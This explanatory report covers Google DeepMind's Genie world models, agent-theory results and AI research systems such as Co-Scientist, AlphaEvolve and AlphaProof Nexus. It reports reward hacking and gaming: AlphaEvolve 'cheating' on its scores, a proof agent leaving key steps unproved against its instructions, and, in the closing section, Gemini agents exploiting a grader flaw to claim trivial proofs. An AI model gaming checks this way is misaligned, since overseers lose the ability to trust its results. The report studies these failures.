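To play, a person supplies a starting picture and then repeatedly picks one of the eight codes, and the dynamics model predicts the next frame after each choice. New players have to try the codes to find out what each one does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. The codes kept the same meanings from scene to scene, even in photographs and children's sketches that looked nothing like the training videos.

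The team also measured how much control the codes gave. They took a real video, inferred its actions and had Genie generate the video again from those actions. Then they generated another version from random actions, and compared both with the original:

control = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred actions) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random actions)

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two pictures match. If the actions made no difference to the video, the difference in PSNR would be about zero. Genie's design scored 1.91 on platform games, while a similar model whose action model worked from compressed frames scored 1.33. Compression had probably removed some of the information about movement the action model needed.

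The same method worked on videos of robot arms. A smaller Genie learned codes that moved the arm up, down and left, and it learned that a bag of crisps changes shape when the arm handles it. This result matters more for Google's plans than the platform games do, because it suggests a model could learn how objects behave from footage alone.

The first Genie was barely playable. It produced about one frame per second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage at the speed of its training videos. If a character walked past a house and then turned back, the house might have changed.

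### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional scenes and replaced the eight codes with a keyboard and mouse. The model could show things correctly when they came back into view, and it could generate different futures from the same frame depending on what the player did. It also made some odd mistakes. In one clip, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

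*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced the first Genie model designed to respond in real time. This is difficult because the model must generate frames consistent with a growing history many times a second. If a player returns to a building after a minute, the model has to use information from a minute earlier. Some other methods keep a three-dimensional record of the world, which makes consistency easier. Genie 3 generates its worlds frame by frame, so they can change more freely, but small errors tend to build up. Users can also type in changes, such as a storm or a new character.

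*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version on 27 October 2026, which adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Users can describe changes while they explore, and Gemini models help plan events and keep the world coherent.

| Model | Announced | Picture | Speed | How long a world lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Early 2024 | Two-dimensional, 160 × 90 pixels | About 1 frame per second | Memory of 16 frames |
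| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Three-dimensional, 360p | Real time only at lower quality | Up to a minute, usually 10 to 20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 frames per second | A few minutes, with a visual memory of about one |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p, with sound | Real time | About a minute of interaction |

The 360p figure for Genie 2 comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Sources give different durations for Genie 4's worlds. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts continuous interaction at around a minute, less than the company gave for Genie 3. Adding sound and realism may have made long sessions harder to sustain.

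Other limits have hardly changed since Genie 3. Google DeepMind warns that details can drift during a long session or after several complicated changes. Genie 4 also struggles with independent agents that share a world, can't reproduce real places exactly, and often garbles text that wasn't in the prompt.

The public can use Genie through Project Genie, an experimental service that Google opened to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)*. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that eligible AI Ultra subscribers would get the new model. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan can join a waiting list, and Google has raised the limit for a Genie 3 session from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).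 On 19 November, Google let outside developers build on Genie 4 (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

### Entertainment

Most of Google DeepMind's published Genie examples are for entertainment. In one, the user rides a dragon in a race through the mountains. In another, the user glides through a landscape where even the river and sky are stained glass. The company also suggests using the models for film-making, education and designing spaces.

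When a user explores one of these scenes, Genie is a tool by all five tests. The user chooses the scene, starts it and decides where to go. Nothing needs approval or undoing, because the dragon race has no effects outside the screen. Genie generates many details the user didn't specify, such as the faces of the other riders, but it doesn't act on the user's behalf.

Google DeepMind's research team builds these models primarily with robots and disaster simulations in mind, rather than entertainment, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, which drew on a May 2026 interview with Parker-Holder and the product manager Diego Rivas. Google had just announced that Genie could use real locations from Street View, its collection of street photographs. A rescue robot might practise in a flooded version of a real street. But the simulation isn't exact, so a city engineer would be unwise to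 use it to decide where that street needs a drain.

### Places to test agents

A generated world is useful for testing an agent because the agent can't have seen it before. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues used Genie 2 to make a forest scene with a red door on one house and a blue door on another. They told an early SIMA agent to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another. SIMA pressed the keys while Genie generated each new frame. Both runs started from the same picture, so SIMA had to use the instruction to pick the right door.

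The researchers also used SIMA to test Genie. They told SIMA to turn around and to go behind the house, which made Genie generate parts of the scene that the original picture didn't show. An agent can do this thousands of times, which makes it a practical way to find places where a world stops making sense.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter repeated the exercise in Genie 3, giving a newer version of SIMA several goals in each world. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results. Genie 3's worlds lasted longer, which allowed longer sequences of actions. But the test was meant to check whether the two systems worked together, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave no success rates, so it is not evidence of how good SIMA was. SIMA could do little besides move around, and people, rather than SIMA, typed the changes that make Genie 3 look so flexible.

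Google DeepMind noted that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates what follows from the agent's actions. This is important for a fair test, because if Genie received the instruction "open the blue door", it might generate a door that opened easily to match. A model could still make the task too easy without being given the goal. If most doors in its training videos opened when pushed, it might rarely generate a locked one.

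A failed test can be misleading too. If the blue door turned red while SIMA was looking elsewhere, SIMA might walk to the wrong house. Researchers would have to watch the video to find out whether the error came from the agent or the world, which would remove much of the advantage of automatic testing.

### Places to train agents

Training an agent in a generated world goes further, because it changes the agent's behaviour. Parker-Holder and colleagues presented Genie 2 as a way round a shortage of varied training environments for agents. The abstract for *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the major AI conference NeurIPS, similarly calls world models a stepping stone to AGI because they can provide an unlimited range of simulations for agents.

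Google has already shown that training agents in Genie's worlds can work, since SIMA 2 improved after practising in Genie 3's towns and cities. But Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 still lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills among its future applications, so this probably isn't yet a routine part of training.

A world model can also help an agent learn from people without the agent ever entering a generated world. Bruce and colleagues used the first Genie's action model to assign one of eight codes to each action in videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game. They then trained an agent to predict which code the expert would use. The agent learned which real button matched each code from just 200 examples, and then did as well as an agent trained on the expert's real buttons throughout.

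Dreamer 4 is a stronger example of practice inside a world model. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind published it in 2025. They trained a world model on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then had an agent practise by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions instead of in the game. The agent's hardest task was to find a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making a series of better tools and mining deep underground, and takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game, although it did so in fewer than 1% of attempts.

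Even this low success rate is impressive, because an agent that practises in a world model's predictions can easily learn behaviour that fails outside them. If the model wrongly predicted that a wooden pickaxe could mine iron, the agent would probably stop making stone ones and get stuck in the real game. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards the agent for anything that works in the simulation, including exploiting its mistakes. In a robot simulation, for example, a cup might stay in the robot's hand when the fingers have barely touched it.

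Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a good reason to accept some of this risk, because its cars rarely meet the strangest and most dangerous situations even though they drive a lot. In February 2026, it adapted Genie 3 into a world model for driving. According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*, Waymo's version produces matching output for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The two have to agree because a car's software uses both. If the cameras showed an overturned lorry across the road and the lidar showed an empty lane, the test would reveal little about how the car would handle a real lorry.

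Waymo can test or train its software in such a world without anyone getting hurt if the software makes a bad choice. Because rare events are also rare in the footage the model learned from, Waymo's engineers have the least evidence that the simulation is realistic in the situations where they need it most. A simulated crash can still show them something to fix, but a long run of successes in simulated storms should reassure them less than the same run on real roads.

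### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Genie and SIMA are separate systems, but an agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must itself contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by four Google DeepMind researchers, proves this. Some researchers had thought agents could manage without one, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

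Their theorem covers a simplified kind of environment with a fixed number of possible situations. The agent can always tell which situation it is in, and it can get from any situation to any other. It has at least two actions to choose from, and the chance that an action leads to a given result never changes. They define a world model as a list of those chances, or a good approximation of that list.

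The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then the garden, or alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer to mend it. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

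The proof shows that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out the list of chances. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn that figure from the robot's choices. The researcher gives it an either-or goal. The robot must press a left or right button, then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed left and the door opens at most 60 times, or if it pressed right and the door opens more than 60 times.

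A competent robot will press the right button, because the door will probably open about 70 times. If the researcher raises the dividing line from 60 to 80, the robot will switch to the left button. The researcher can find where the switch happens by trying the numbers in between. If it happens at about 70, the door's chance of opening is about 70%. By repeating this for every situation, action and result, the researcher can build a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

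Real agents make mistakes, especially when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, so the point at which they switch is a little blurred. Longer goals make it sharper, much as 1,000 tosses reveal more about a coin than ten. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true chance of some result, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits:

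| Steps in the longest goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as possible | Agent at least 50% as successful as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 32 percentage points |
| 101 | 7 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

The length of the goals matters much more than the agent's success rate. Even an agent that does half as well as possible on goals with 1,001 steps must have a fairly accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model at all. Richens and colleagues prove this separately by describing an agent that always makes the best choice for its next step but whose choices reveal nothing about the underlying probabilities.

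The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose something happens 1% of the time, and the agent is at least 90% as successful as possible on goals with 101 steps. The error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might behave as if the event never happened. This is a serious limitation for a self-driving car, which could have an excellent overall success rate even if it had learned very little about lorries lying on their sides.

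The team also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the chances with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being reliable at everything, though the test environment was far simpler than a kitchen.

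The theorem doesn't cover SIMA 2 because SIMA 2 sees only what is on the screen. It also requires an environment that stays the same, which the real world doesn't. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't see everything. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in the way a person does.

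### When does a world model become part of an agent?

The theorem shows that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, but not that a world model must be an agent. A model could predict the weather perfectly without preferring any kind of weather. Similarly, Genie can predict what happens if a character walks off a cliff or turns back, but someone else chooses which she does.

A world model by itself behaves like a tool, because it predicts what would happen if an action were taken but doesn't choose the action. Some researchers rely on this difference between predicting and acting in their plans for very advanced AI that would only make predictions. The difference also gives some support to the idea of AGI as a tool, because it means a system could contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any goal of its own.

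The difference is easy to remove, though. Richens and colleagues describe planning as using a world model and a goal to decide how to act. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to go through the blue door. She could write a program that proposes possible movements, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and picks the one that brings the robot closest to the door. If the program sends that movement to the robot and repeats the process, the whole system is an agent, even though the world model inside it hasn't changed.

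This would take a lot of computation with today's Genie. A robot with five possible movements has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten movements. Simulating even 1,000 ten-second futures would take a single copy of Genie, running in real time, almost three hours. Google could run many copies at once or build a faster model, but for now Genie is better suited to giving agents practice in advance than to helping them decide on the spot.

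Google DeepMind has come close to joining the parts in a robot demonstration for Genie 4. Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie received the steps as captions while it generated the scene. The robot existed only in the generated video, but Google DeepMind's real robots also receive instructions in ordinary language from a planning model. Much of the work of turning this kind of simulation into action might therefore be sending the same captions to a real robot.

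The demonstration is weak evidence that Argon's plan would succeed, because Genie tends to show whatever its user describes. One of its sample prompts has a robot arm drip liquid into a laboratory plate and set off tiny electric sparks, which most liquids would not do. Similarly, the caption "the robot lifts the cup" might produce a video of a successful lift even if a real robot would drop the cup. The SIMA tests are a much better check because Genie received only the agent's actions and had to predict the outcome.

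Google uses the term "world model" for both the model and the agent. Google's *Project Genie* defines a world model as something that simulates the dynamics of an environment, "predicting how they evolve and how actions affect ...", which describes a tool. But when Google announced its plan for a universal assistant in May 2025, it said it wanted to make Gemini a "world model" that could "make plans and imagine new experiences". Making plans requires a goal as well as predictions. Google also wanted the assistant to act on its user's behalf, so the finished product would be an agent with a world model inside it.

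Researchers outside Google use the term "world model" just as loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators and learned simulators, but also to models that predict actions along with what the agent will see next. Because models of the last kind propose what to do, a reader who learns that Gemini is becoming a world model can't tell from the term whether it will only predict or also act.

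Gemini and Genie remain separate products. In Genie 4, Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan events in the simulated world, such as a crowd's reaction. If Gemini gets better at long tasks in the real world, the theorem makes it likely that it will contain some kind of world model, whether or not Google sets out to build one.

Genie itself fits the description of a tool very well, as does a flight simulator, which does nothing until somebody uses it. But airlines buy flight simulators to train pilots, and Google DeepMind similarly writes that training and testing agents in more realistic worlds "brings us closer to their successful deployment in the physical world".

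## Do Google's research systems still leave the science to scientists?

AlphaFold leaves almost all of the science to its users, who supply a protein's sequence and decide what to do with the predicted structure.

Protein folding suited AI unusually well. In a discussion with Manyika, Hassabis named three conditions for a scientific problem that today's AI can handle: it should have a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and an easy way to measure success. Folding met all three, but somebody had to choose it, and Hassabis said that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". Google's later research systems do more of the work between choosing a question and accepting an answer.

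### Hypotheses that compete with each other

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, in February 2025. It suggests ideas that might be worth testing. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and can add constraints, papers or ideas of their own. A supervisor agent then shares out the work among six others:

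- The generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
- The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first quickly and then with a web search. It also breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks them one by one.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which two hypotheses at a time meet in a simulated debate and one wins.
- The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. Its revisions enter the tournament as new competitors, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.
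- The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and match close rivals.
- The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 and moves up or down as it wins or loses. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability:

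1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat a new one about 76% of the time. But the rating only measures how often Gemini picks one hypothesis over another, without testing either in cells or patients. Gottweis and colleagues found that across 203 research goals, ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked, and they acknowledge that the ratings aren't an independent measure of quality.

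Experts provided a more independent check, using 11 goals they had written themselves. They ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three ordinary AI models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but its lead was very small, since random ranking would have given every system an average of about 2.5.

### What happened in the laboratory

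The laboratory tests are better evidence. In the first, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses. Oncologists reviewed its 30 best suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five to try on leukaemia cells in dishes. Three of the five made the cells less viable. One of these, binimetinib, worked at very low doses in most of the cell types, but it had shown limited success in an earlier trial on leukaemia patients.

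The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback while it worked. Experts chose three drugs from its list, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. Its strength varied enormously between cell types:

| Cells | Dose of KIRA6 that cut viability by half |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nanomolar |
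| TK6 (comparison cells without leukaemia) | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nanomolar |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells, which suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare other cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed much higher doses of KIRA6 than the comparison cells did, so the drug would harm the comparison cells first. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one type of leukaemia cell, the drugs in five of these combinations worked better together than separately. Three combinations did so in another type, and only two did in both.

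In a second study, on liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that help switch genes on and off, and drugs to act on them. Experts chose three targets to test on lab-grown miniature livers. Drugs for two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and one of those drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat cancer.

The third test concerned pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance into many species of bacteria. Researchers had discovered how these pieces spread so widely but hadn't yet published the answer. They asked Co-Scientist, and after two days its top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses. This is impressive because Co-Scientist couldn't have looked the answer up. But the researchers had supplied the question, and they already knew from their own experiments that it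 was a good one.

In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal for the drug combinations, and experts spent about three hours choosing what to test. That makes roughly four hours of expert time before the laboratory work began, nearly all of it at the start and end of the process. Experts spent similar amounts of time on the other two studies. The scientists said Co-Scientist did work that would have taken them days or weeks.

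*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the leukaemia results support the claim that Co-Scientist produced candidates that worked in dishes "in expert-guided settings", but not a broader claim about scientific discovery. This seems right, because the oncologists chose five of the 30 drugs and the team reports no results for the other 25. That makes it hard to know how much of the success came from the ranking and how much from the oncologists.

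### Programs that compete for a score

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can score the answers, so it can test its own proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it in May 2025 as an agent that improves computer programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluation function, which is code that gives each new program a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

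1. It selects some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes. A fast model supplies many ideas and a more capable one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs go into a database, from which the next round begins.

An AlphaEvolve run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted a record 593 equal spheres around a central sphere so that they all touched it without overlapping. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

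Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. The percentage reduction is greater for larger grids, because a computer can split them into 4 × 4 blocks, split those blocks again, and use the new method at each level. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of multiplications for N × N grids as roughly N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. For a grid with 4,096 rows, which splits six times, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies the system to the related theoretical question of how slowly the number of multiplications can grow as grids get larger.

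Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computers. One program AlphaEvolve wrote schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another sped up a calculation inside Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has very slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported results in several sciences. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which then made 30% fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants. It also helped another model find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, up from 14%. Google's chip designers now use AlphaEvolve regularly, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview for business customers.

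### Who writes the score?

The score matters because AlphaEvolve optimizes for whatever the evaluation function rewards. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides that function. In a newer interface, the user can describe a problem in a sentence or two, and an AI assistant drafts the evaluation function and everything else.

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave this interface to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Many were happy to let the assistant guess what they wanted and then correct its guess, but the corrections took a lot of work. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve got a high score by creating a new kind of list and changing what "length" meant for it. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

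Even an accurate score can fail to guide AlphaEvolve's search. One mathematician wanted to cut a set of edges with as few flat slices as possible. AlphaEvolve soon found an easy solution and then got stuck, because a solution that used fewer slices but missed a few edges scored no better than one that missed most of them. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that a solution that cut 99% of them might look nothing like a complete one. A member of Google's team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let AlphaEvolve explore incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. To choose a score, they had to know what would count as progress on the problem.

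Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve works best as a scientific instrument that an expert has to steer and calibrate, like an electron microscope. This is good evidence for calling it a tool. But unlike a badly adjusted microscope, which gives a blurred picture, AlphaEvolve can give an excellent score for the wrong thing.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Google's agents for mathematics go further. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that produced a research paper on a problem in arithmetic geometry without any human intervention. One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, another looks for flaws, and a third repairs them. If a flaw is too serious to repair, Aletheia starts again, and it can also report that it has failed.

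Aletheia also attempted 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four by itself. Luong and Mirrokni graded the geometry paper as publishable and all four Erdős solutions as less significant. As of February 2026, they claimed no major advances. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, counts 13 Erdős problems that the project addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight whose solutions were already in the literature. Finding an existing solution is useful, but it is closer to searching the literature than to doing new mathematics.

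Ordinary written proofs can contain unnoticed mistakes, and experts need a lot of time to check them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, whose agents avoid this by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The most capable agent solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

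The checking matters because the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a supporting statement that it left unproved, even when its instructions forbade this. It also relied on "established" results that didn't exist. Lean catches both errors because it rejects any proof with a missing step.

But Lean can't check whether a proof answers the question someone meant to ask. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent proved a version that used the wrong sense of "density", and it solved the intended versions only after the team corrected the statements. It also solved a version of a problem set by the mathematician Ben Green, who then explained that he had meant complex numbers, not real ones. The team gave the agent a possible counterexample to the correct version, and the agent proved that it worked. People had to judge what each question meant, although machines are taking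 over some of this work too. Gemini translated all 492 of the sequence conjectures into Lean, and people reviewed the translations of those the agent had proved.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which asks for human judgement at the start. In one example, a mathematician wants to work on the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner. A coordinating agent first asks which version of the problem interests the mathematician and what kind of result would be useful. It then drafts a research question and a set of goals, which the mathematician edits. The agent waits for formal approval before assigning other agents to read papers, write software and run a search.

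Google's browser agents mostly ask for approval before a purchase or a message, after they have already made choices such as which restaurant to use. The co-mathematician asks before it makes any important choice, which gives its user more control over the direction of the work. It also scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, which was a record in May 2026.

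### Agents that work on the next Gemini

Google DeepMind is also delegating some of its own research to AI agents. Kavukcuoglu said on the company's podcast in November 2026 that agents now control part of its computing power and use it for experiments on the next Gemini. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that the agents choose the experiments, manage the budget and carry out the work. According to Schock, they also evaluate the results.

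Google hasn't disclosed how much of its computing power the agents control, or which experiments they run. The agents might be using 1% of it to adjust minor settings, or a third of it to test new designs. The 1% cut in training time from AlphaEvolve doesn't show how much of the research agents did, because it measures the effect of one improvement.

Kavukcuoglu also said on the podcast that recursive self-improvement was still some way off. In Schock's summary, he described each generation of Gemini as a one-off, built by hand. But in an interview published only days later, on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

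He probably used the term in two senses. On the podcast, he seems to have meant a process that improves Gemini with little or no human help. In the later interview, he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug the next model. He didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and he said that people would keep overseeing it (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The second, weaker sense resembles the "soft self-improvement" that Hassabis described in May. But an agent that chooses experiments takes over a decision that a researcher used to make, so it does more than make an engineer more productive.

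The pace of releases is weak evidence of how much the agents contribute. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they differ in how they balance speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of one model quickly without help from agents.

Kavukcuoglu also said the laboratory is moving from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion to one general approach for both science and products.

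### Which parts have moved to machines?

People still choose the problem and accept the result in most of these systems, while machines do much of the work in between:

| Part of the work | Co-Scientist | AlphaEvolve | AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Scientist | Scientist | Mathematicians | People set the overall aim, and agents choose some experiments |
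| Proposing answers | Agents | Gemini models | Agents | Agents, for some experiments |
| Testing them | People, in a laboratory | Evaluation function | Lean | Agents, for some experiments |
| Setting the standard | Scientist, with default criteria from Google | Scientist, often from an AI draft | The rules of logic, applied to a statement that people check | Not disclosed |
| Ranking the answers | Agents | Evaluation function | Agents rank unfinished proofs | Agents, at least in part |
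| Accepting the result | Scientist | Scientist | Lean checks the proof, and people check that it answers the question | People keep oversight, but the details are not public |

In *Daedalus*, Hassabis forecast that hypotheses would come from human experts for the next decade or so. That is hard to reconcile with the second row, because Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and Google had introduced it about a year before the interview appeared. Hassabis and Manyika both co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, which describes the system as "a collaborator to scientists". Hassabis thought AI might take on that role only after the decade had passed.

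The best defence of the forecast is that Hassabis had grander hypotheses in mind. He told Manyika that AI lacked the creativity to come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has shaped mathematics since 1859. Choosing a promising drug from a list of 2,300 is a much smaller task. But most scientists spend most of their careers on hypotheses of the smaller kind, so if he meant only the grander ones, his forecast leaves much less of the work to scientists than it seems to.

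Mathematicians have also begun to use machines to develop conjectures. Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped Tsoukalas and colleagues formulate two variants of a famous conjecture about graphs (networks of points and lines), and their agent proved one of the variants. The agent also proved a graph conjecture that a program called Graffiti had posed in 1996. Software produced both the Graffiti conjecture and its proof, though people decided that the conjecture was worth trying to prove.

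### Is the scientist still directing the work?

Google can reply that a scientist who sets the problem and checks the answer is directing the research, no matter how much of the work AI does in between. Luong and Mirrokni write that Gemini works "under direction from expert mathematicians", and the same announcement presents a paper written without human intervention. Both descriptions can be true if experts chose the problem and judged the result. Google also relies on outside experts to decide which problems are worth solving. In its *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, five research institutions agree to help identify suitable ones.

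The reply strongly supports the claim that people choose the goals, but it supports the word "tool" less well, as was also true for Spark's broader tasks. Co-Scientist's users write a goal, wait, and come back to a ranked list. The head of a laboratory does much the same when giving a doctoral student a question and examining the thesis three years later, and nobody would call the student a tool.

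How much a scientist directs the research also depends on what the system shows them. In mathematics, Lean makes it fairly safe to ignore thousands of failed attempts. In biology, an oncologist who reads only the top 30 suggestions doesn't see the rest, and the order depends on Gemini's preferences. Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could make research more uniform. If 50 laboratories asked Co-Scientist about the same cancer, they might all test much the same drugs.

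However, some evidence suggests that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve choose more questions than before. Those in Bäuerle and colleagues' study said it let them try ideas they would never have had the time or programming skill to pursue. One described the new attitude as "well, let's try that".

Scientists could have fewer decisions to make if machines also ran the experiments. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, so that it could propose a hypothesis, test it and learn from the result without waiting for anyone. The oncologists would then no longer pick five drugs out of 30. They could still choose the disease and judge the final answer, but the system might run many rounds of experiments in between.

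## What happened when Gemini agents went beyond their instructions?

A scientist who leaves the middle of a project to AI agents relies on them to follow the rules set at the start. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which some agents broke the rules they were given. Paglieri and five colleagues gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them not to cheat. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the team wanted to see how a large group of agents would work together and had not planned to test their honesty.

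Each agent had a mathematical persona and a separate environment. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures, all written in the proof-checking language Lean. Agents could post on a bulletin board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a solution, the system copied it into the library and removed the problem from the pool.

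The researchers instructed the agents to produce "mathematically genuine" proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get round the checks and give it no credit. The warning turned out to be false, because only the grader enforced the rule.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, about one every 92 seconds. Then the grader misread an answer from an agent called prover-theta. The agent worked around the fault and noticed a more serious one: an agent could change what a problem meant without changing its wording, and the grader would accept a proof of something trivial. Within 27 minutes, agents had used this flaw to get credit for all 34 remaining problems, about one every 48 seconds. Those problems were probably harder, so the sudden speed should have looked suspicious to anyone watching.

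People checked that AlphaProof Nexus was proving the intended statements, but here that job fell to the grader.

### How the cheating spread

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents behaved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of Google's rivals, but the figures are Google DeepMind's own:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instruction |
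| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without learning about the flaw |

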